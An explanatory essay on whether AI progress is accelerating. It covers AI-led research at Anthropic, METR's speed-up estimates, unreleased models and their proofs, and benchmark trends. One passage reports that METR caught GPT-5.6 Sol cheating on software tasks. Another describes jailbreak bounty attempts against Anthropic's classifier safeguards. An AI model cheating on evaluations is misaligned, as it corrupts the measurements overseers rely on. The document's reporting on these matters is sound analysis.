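The main argument for a sudden advance is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected it to arrive in stages. AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects on its own. Researchers at the leading companies took the possibility of explosive growth more seriously than academics did.

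The loop does not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. As an invented example, suppose that AI does all the research, that a model twice as capable works twice as fast, and that the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes just under seven, and any number of doublings would fit within four years, although physical limits would end the sequence at some point. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. Disagreements about an explosion are largely about how much more research each doubling needs than the one before.

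Progress could also jump without any such loop if someone found a rare, large idea. A training method that needed a hundredth of the computing power would let its discoverer leap ahead without buying more chips. The transformer and training models to reason at length were both large ideas, but neither had its full effect at once. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, while companies built larger models and gathered more data. o1 followed years of attempts that often failed. The wait might be shorter now, because companies already have huge data centres in which to try a new idea.

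### What the companies report

If recursive self-improvement has begun, it should be visible inside the companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic argued for publishing this kind of evidence. It estimated that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

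*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the ratings. This is a serious attempt at measurement, but Anthropic relied on Claude to judge Claude's own contribution.

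Claude's share of the work is also not the same as the gain in research speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, or smaller, if Claude leads mostly on tasks that weren't slowing research down.

METR looked at results instead. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered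 in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, and few of its staff seem to have expected this result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But METR's estimate is fragile, because other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. The evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration is largely redacted, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on that point.

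Mowshowitz notes that anyone who looks only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview in an otherwise unchanged trend. The sustained acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. People who rely on public models might therefore learn months late that the pace has changed.

Anthropic's own account was more cautious than METR's. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure plausible. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause, so the company had a reason to round down, although AI companies are often suspected of exaggerating. METR's *Review of the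 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. In an interview a month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He also credited it with the faster pace of new releases (Faridi, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

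The two statements are less contradictory than they sound. Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely, to mean that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company might need that help just to keep up its old pace, so AI could be a major factor without progress speeding up. Things may also have changed between the October analysis and the interview. Still, the October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes newer figures, because it rests on measurements and an executive in a close race with other laboratories has an obvious reason to sound optimistic.

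### What could hold progress back

Researchers need to test their ideas, and AI can't make an experiment run faster on the same chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this implies if METR is right that progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A model's capability depends on both training compute and methods. If better methods normally supply half of the growth in capability and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If they supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

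Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so output grows with the square root of labour when computing power stays fixed. Labour must then increase by a factor of four to nine. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, her final guess is a factor of about ten, equivalent to every researcher at Anthropic having ten days to work for each day that passes outside.

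Cotra notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but those reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because so few people took part and because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

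Both sides can use Cotra's model. In it, ten times as much labour only doubles progress, as someone who believes in bottlenecks would expect. But this kind of bottleneck slows progress without stopping it. Another tenfold increase in labour would still make methods improve about three times as fast, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. The gain would be smaller if experiments matter more than Cotra assumes. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

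Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, partly because of regulation and the need to check for harm. They see this as a reason to ask whether testing could be faster, and don't assume that current institutions must stay as they are.

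This argument is strong against a sudden transformation of everyday life but weaker against a sudden advance inside a laboratory, where the company that builds the model also uses it and needs little outside permission to do so.

Kapoor and colleagues have a separate argument that does apply inside the laboratory. AI has improved quickly at tasks where success is easy to check, but they see a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. METR's finding is compatible with this because it concerns well-specified tasks. Much of AI research involves raising a score, which suits current models well. Choosing which question to work on has no such score, and if models stay poor at it, the need for people to do it will continue to limit progress. The test covered only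 particular agents, though, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it as models improve.

Williams tries to weigh the two sides by separating the direction of a prediction from its speed and scale. He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and few claims are more extraordinary than the prediction that AI will bring the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Yet he finds none of the sceptical arguments decisive. He thinks they show, at most, that believers in superintelligence are wrong about how fast and how far AI will go, and that the best of these arguments aren't objections to the predicted direction.

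That seems right, but a claim that progress will jump is about speed, so agreement about direction does little to settle it. Williams's general scepticism is strongest against the prediction that the world will be transformed within a few years, since that requires the research loop to take hold, the resulting systems to be as powerful as predicted, and institutions to adapt quickly. It is much weaker against the claim that research at one company has roughly doubled its pace, which is far less extraordinary and has some support from METR's measurements.

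## Documented cases of models kept from the public

Companies have incentives both to hide a model and to sell it. For some models, they have disclosed enough dates to show how long the public waited, which is partial evidence of how those incentives balance in practice.

The release lags below run from the earliest date a model is known to have existed inside the company to the day ordinary paying customers could use it, so most are minimums.

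| Model | First known internal existence | First leak or announcement | Limited outside access | General release | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, end of training | First leak unknown; announced 14 March 2023 | 2022, outside testers; 7 February 2023, inside Bing | 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | Unknown; by July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
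| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026, first internal use | Leaked March 2026; announced 7 April | 7 April 2026, Project Glasswing | 9 June 2026, as the updated Fable 5 | 105 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown; by about late June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By 1 August 2026 | 1 August 2026 | September 2026, day unknown | September 2026, day unknown | At least 31 |
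| Research version of Claude (Anthropic) | By 10 August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Navier–Stokes model (OpenAI) | 28 August 2026, start of training | 8 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude model behind the Riemann proof (Anthropic) | Unknown; by November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### GPT-4 and the Olympiad model

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, the safety document OpenAI published with it. Bill Gates later wrote that in September 2022 he watched OpenAI's model correctly answer 59 of 60 questions from an advanced high-school biology exam. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November with a version of the older GPT-3.5, so the public got a weaker model than the one the company already had.

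OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. Some people used the model before its release through a new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which opened to a limited group on 7 February 2023. Microsoft did not confirm that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 until 14 March, so for five weeks these users had access to the most capable model anyone was offering without knowing which model it was.

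OpenAI publicly announced its 2025 Olympiad model, but nobody outside the company could use it. The model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. It worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as human contestants do, without the internet or other tools, and three former medallists marked its proofs for OpenAI. Google DeepMind got the same score with an unreleased version of Gemini, whose proofs the Olympiad's own coordinators marked. So OpenAI was well ahead of what the public could use, but it had no clear lead over its main rival.

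It is unknown whether OpenAI ever released that model, and there may be no clear answer, since a company can build a model's methods into later products without releasing the model itself. The ability spread fairly quickly. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and reported that it also solved five of the six problems. The problems and their solutions had been public for four months by then, which makes the later score somewhat less impressive. Still, the advance that had surprised many of OpenAI's own staff in July, or something close to it, was free to download before the end of the year.

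### Claude Mythos

Anthropic first deployed a version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that a data leak exposed the model in March and that Fortune then reported its existence.

On 7 April, 42 days after the first internal use, Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and called it a "step change" in capabilities. It declined to sell the model to the general public because of the model's ability to find security weaknesses. Anthropic instead gave access to a limited group of cyber-defenders and companies that run critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

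Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 105 days after it first used Mythos Preview internally and 63 days after it announced that model. Fable 5 was an updated version, and Anthropic never released Mythos Preview itself to the public. The same day, it gave its Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer restrictions. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases, at less than half the price.

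Fable 5 also came without the abilities that had caused the delay. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such substitution. For most purposes, the public waited 105 days for a model of Mythos's standard. On 9 June most people still could not use a model of that standard for hacking, and Anthropic did not intend to change that. *Beware delaying public deployment* still counted Mythos as unreleased after four months. Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 for a time after the launch, and US export controls affected its availability.

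Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Cost may also have contributed to the wait. Mythos Preview was more than twice as expensive to use as Fable 5. Even for Fable 5, Anthropic expected so much demand that it planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks, until it had enough capacity.

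### What outsiders made of the claims about Mythos

Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software makers had not yet fixed most of them, so Anthropic published details of only a few, and outsiders could not check the total.

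Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, largely supported the claim about hacking skill. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulation had no active defenders, and the institute would not conclude that the model could break into a well-protected company.

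The security firm AISLE doubted that the ability was so exclusive. It gave small, cheap models pieces of code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and the models spotted many of the flaws. This is good evidence that recognising such a flaw does not take a frontier model, but weaker evidence against Anthropic's claim, because someone had already chosen the right few lines of code, and most of the difficulty lies in finding them among millions.

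*Beware delaying public deployment* accepted that Mythos was powerful but questioned whether it was too dangerous to release. The post judged the risk of a global catastrophe from models at that level to be quite low. It tentatively favoured releasing Mythos soon after training, partly because wide public use is valuable for finding out what a model can do. It conceded that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term.

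Some of the claims Anthropic made in June had better support than others. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Stripe is an outside user, but Anthropic chose which customers' reports to publish. For a separate test, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data on how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models predicted the results better than sophisticated models built specially for proteins. This is one of the better tests because the models are unlikely to have seen unpublished data in training.

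In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of older Claude models about 80% of the time. A laboratory working independently corroborated one hypothesis, about a protein in the bacterium E. coli. This shows that the model can have a good idea, but a single case is little evidence of how often it does.

Outsiders also tested the safeguards. Participants in a public bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the restrictions on almost any request, and found none. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic reported this and wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible.

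GPT-5.6 is hard to compare with Mythos because few of its dates are known. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from about late June, mentions that the US government was restricting the model's public release. By 6 October OpenAI's website listed GPT-5.6 among the company's recent models, so OpenAI presumably released it between those dates. The lag before release could be anything from weeks to many months, depending on when OpenAI's staff began using the model.

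### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 came from the same model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. The October release helps separate the model's ability from the large amount of computing behind the earlier result.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, which Constantin reports fall into 372 families of related results. The model succeeded on about 18% of the problems if each manuscript settled one, or about 9% if each family counts as one success. Neither figure is a proper success rate, because one problem can lead to several papers and the results differ enormously in importance. But OpenAI did disclose the number of problems it tried, which Willison had criticised it for omitting in August.

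The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the public can buy. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Vast amounts of computing therefore can't explain most of these results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) contrasts this with the Navier–Stokes effort, on which OpenAI spent millions of dollars.

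OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs, but not all. It warned that some results without a Lean version could have problems, and promised to correct errors quickly and keep every earlier version public. One mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes doubted that all the results had been properly checked. The proofs with Lean versions deserve much more confidence than the rest, so 722 is better understood as a count of manuscripts than of established theorems. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, gives a slightly lower count of 706 results.

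The best-known result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, often called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zero has a real part above some fixed number smaller than 1. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Contrary to OpenAI's usual procedure, a person had edited the paper to make it easier to read. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the argument, which sets it apart from other recent AI proofs.

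A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had published guidelines for AI laboratories. The group asked them to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and to stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI provided ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on the problems attempted. It rejected the request to stop such tests, arguing that it has to evaluate internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists. It also said it was working to release the model.

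The mathematicians wanted access for a practical reason. Outsiders can check a Lean proof without the model that wrote it, but they need the model to find out whether it would succeed again, how much the choice of problem mattered, and what it gets wrong when nobody is selecting the results. The ten summaries the company chose are a small sample of 722 papers.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

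OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result was the best on the subject for about six weeks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had also been working on fluids, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that Alpöge obtained the proof by patiently prompting one of Anthropic's unreleased models, though it is unknown which one.

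Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which an employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model failed to prove it but showed that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. Anthropic wrote on 10 August that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. The full proof appeared only 102 days later. The two models may have been different, and Alpöge guided the second attempt, so the comparison does not show how much of the progress came from a better model.

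Alpöge's note includes a timeline that Claude compiled. It begins on 6 October with the Stepanov determinant, an idea that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, traces to OpenAI's release that day. On 20 October Alpöge settled on a standard way of weighting the prime numbers. The timeline ends on 16 November with the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement that covers a family of similar functions. He published four days later, 45 days after the first entry.

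Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, traces the argument to a method Sergei Stepanov found in the late 1960s for proving an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. There, the task is to show that an equation can't have too many solutions. Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero to a high multiplicity, which roughly means it stays very flat there. The degree of a polynomial limits how many zeros it can have, counting each zero as many times as its multiplicity. Each solution counts many times toward that limit, so there can't be many solutions.

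Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. The chain gets longer as the argument covers more prime numbers. Alpöge had steered the work towards a situation where something like this might succeed, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore impressive evidence of what an expert can do with an unreleased model, but the October papers are stronger evidence of what such a model does from a single prompt.

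Checking the proof took very little time for a result of this size. Alpöge released 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day the Lean community had declared "full confidence" in the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four separate checks, all finished on 21 November without errors. Every file compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no added assumptions. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each logical step, accepted everything, as did a second, independently written kernel. Members of the community also read the definitions to confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis.

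Two days after the announcement, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. A version in ordinary prose, drafted with Claude, was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. A much shorter Lean proof followed on 25 November.

Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the Sunday night to ask about announcing the result, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). He published on the Friday, a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. He called the timing "horrible" but rejected the cynical explanation for it. For several days, Anthropic's leadership had reason to believe that one of its models had helped to solve the most famous problem in mathematics, and the public, including people buying the company's new shares, did not know.

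### How large the leads were, and how long they lasted

Companies have repeatedly held models that were clearly better than anything they sold. GPT-4 and Mythos are the strongest examples, because outsiders eventually used both, or a close successor, and could compare them with what had been on sale. For the mathematical models, the evidence is the proofs themselves, and the Lean files would be hard to explain if talk of better private models were only marketing.

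The size of a lead is harder to establish. The natural test of the Navier–Stokes model's lead would be to give Astra, its public predecessor, the same 4,000 problems and the same computing power. A public model might have solved many of them if someone had tried it on them. The hidden lead may also be larger in mathematics than in other work, where answers are harder to check. Mythos's lead extended across software, biology and security, although Anthropic and its partners produced much of that evidence.

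The known lags run from at least a month for Astra to about seven months for GPT-4. These figures don't show whether lags are shrinking, because each is measured from a different event. GPT-4's lag runs from the end of training, Mythos's from first internal use and Astra's from a published result, and counting from a later event makes a lag shorter. Three models from two companies would be too few to establish a trend even if the lags were measured the same way.

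In the 2026 cases, companies withheld models from the public for longer than they kept them secret. OpenAI disclosed the Navier–Stokes model 11 days after training began, and it was still unavailable four weeks later. Anthropic announced Mythos 63 days before Fable 5 went on sale, and the leak came even earlier. A company can gain prestige by announcing a famous proof without releasing the model. Outsiders may well first learn of a new capability from a public result, and get access much later or not at all.

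A company whose unreleased model is ahead of anything the public can use is often not ahead of its rivals. Google matched OpenAI's Olympiad score that same summer. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI had disclosed 73 days earlier. They had been working on closely related questions long before OpenAI started, so they didn't have to catch up from nothing. Still, their result suggests that two companies had models of roughly similar power, or at least that skilled people could make up the difference.

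The longest known lag in the documented cases is under eight months, and none involves a model that was years ahead. The capabilities that companies revealed were mostly stronger versions of ones earlier models already had. Their timing was much more surprising. Only days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters' central estimate for when it would be solved was 2035.

### Models nobody has disclosed

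The table cannot include models that companies have never mentioned and nobody has leaked. This affects the lags as well as the number of cases. Suppose a company finishes ten models, sells six of them after an average of 100 days, announces two others without releasing them, and says nothing about the last two. The known lags would average 100 days even if the other four models stayed private for a decade, because a lag is recorded only when a model goes on sale.

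The selection can also make private models look better than they are. A company has good reason to reveal an unreleased model that has proved a famous theorem, but little reason to mention one that turned out mediocre. The table probably leaves out many failed or abandoned models, which don't matter to someone worried about hidden breakthroughs. It might also leave out a model so valuable or dangerous that its owner told no one, and we can't estimate how likely that is from the disclosed cases.

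Testimony provides a little more evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. That is far more than the two sources behind the Q* story, and it makes it likely that other strong unreleased models exist. But employees' fear is a poor measure of capability, since a model can alarm its makers by being unpredictable as well as by being unusually able.

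## What measurements of AI progress show

Whether a new model counts as a breakthrough depends on what the earlier trend led people to expect. A single test is a poor measure of that trend, because models soon get nearly every question right. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. That tier can no longer show whether the next model is slightly or far better.

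### How the two main measures work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Not all models have taken the same tests, but Globaia, a site that charts the data, explains that models which took several benchmarks make it possible to estimate how hard each benchmark is. For example, if one model took both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, its results connect the two, so a model that took only the easy test can be compared with a model that took only the hard one. Each model then gets the single score that best fits all its results.

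The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Old scores also move by a few points when Epoch adds models and benchmarks and refits the index. Lee gave Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November its score was 169.

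METR's time horizon uses a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that take from a few seconds to many hours. A model then attempts each task several times. It succeeds less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this decline. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may finish much faster, and it can't reliably do every two-hour job.

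METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-2 (2019) at about two seconds, o1-preview (September 2024) at 22 minutes and o3 (April 2025) at 91 minutes, according to figures reprinted by Epoch AI. In its original 2025 study, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, it found a doubling time of a little over four months since 2023, or roughly a sevenfold increase each year.

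METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because the model could do nearly all the tasks. METR can't measure stronger models precisely without many more long tasks. Cheating also complicates measurement, because a model's time horizon depends partly on how evaluators count the attempts in which it cheated. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

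### The speed-up of 2024

Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

The April date is much less certain than it sounds, because only 17 models set a record in those four years. The 90% confidence interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the size of the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The fit also uses two connected lines, so it can't show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the fitted line would have to start climbing faster before then to reach them, so the bend could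 fall in April even if nothing special happened that month.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump in capabilities when it compared eight kinds of curve. It fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted later scores. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so scores jumped in 2024 and then rose faster than before. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

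Reasoning models brought a jump in measured AI progress, but the faster trend that followed mattered more. In trend lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026, reasoning models start at about 137 points in mid-September 2024, when the older trend was just under 133. That jump of a little under five points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate of 6 points a year. The new rate is 14 points a year, so over two years the faster trend added another 16 points compared with the old one.

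Around the time of the change in reasoning, companies also made heavier use of reinforcement learning and gave models more computing power for each answer. A surge in chip supply is a less likely explanation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly six times in 2023.

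The speed-up may also be narrower than these figures suggest. A fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools, and companies may not have trained their models for this kind of work. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that showed a speed-up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so progress in other kinds of work may have sped up less.

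### The record of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the ECI, above the previous high of 169, set by Astra. Epoch AI's trend line for that week gives a central prediction of 168 for the next record model, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore at the top of the range, about five months ahead of the trend.

If the trend had not changed, about one in 20 record-setting models should score that high or higher. More than a dozen models have set records since September 2024, so one such result is not very surprising. o1 made a larger jump in December 2024, when it beat the previous record by six points. The comparison is slightly rough because Epoch changed its scoring method shortly before the release, moving the scores of stronger models by about one point on average.

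Bogaart and colleagues called the score notable but "just one data point". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon followed, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists it alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Because two companies have models at about the same level, the score is less likely to be a fluke in one model's test results. It is still too early to call this a change of trend like the one in 2024, because that would require the next several records to keep pulling away from the old trend line.

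A single score also hides a lot of variation. In September, Astra had the highest score in mathematics, at 170, but Lee found that it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Hong tested six models, including the two that lead the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Someone who tries AI on one task and comes back a year later may see a breakthrough where the trend shows none. The reason is the shape of the curve that relates ability to success. In its mathematics index, Epoch AI models the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

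p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

In an invented example, a is 1 and ability rises by one unit every three months, starting two units below a task's difficulty. At the start, p = 1 / (1 + e²) = 1 / 8.39, or about 12%. A year later, ability is two units above the difficulty, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 1 / 1.135, or about 88%.

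| Month | Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 73% |
| 12 | 2 | 88% |

If ability grew at the same rate for three years, the success rate on a task could rise from 0.2% to 12% in the first year, from 12% to 88% in the second, and from 88% to 99.8% in the third. Few people would notice the first year's growth, and in the third year people might say that progress had stalled.

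In six months of 2026, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best ECI score stayed fairly close to its trend over those months.

When scores are low, a doubling can also suggest more progress than there was. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on projects representative of paid remote work, the best model completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety reports that Claude Fable 5 raised this to 16.1% in 2026, about double the score of the next-best model. If success rates follow a logistic curve as ability rises, going from 8% to 16% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to about 69%. The projects vary in difficulty, so a single curve is only an approximation,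 but the improvement in ability was probably smaller than "double" suggests. An employer would still get twice as many finished projects.

Researchers argued about the same problem in 2022 and 2023 under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero until the model reached about 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. If abilities really appear like this, nobody can foresee them by extrapolating from smaller models, and a laboratory's own next model could surprise it.

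Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness usually came from the scoring. If a model earns a point only when all five digits of an answer are right, raising its accuracy on each digit from 60% to 90% raises its score from about 8% (0.6⁵) to about 59% (0.9⁵). They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When they gave partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly.

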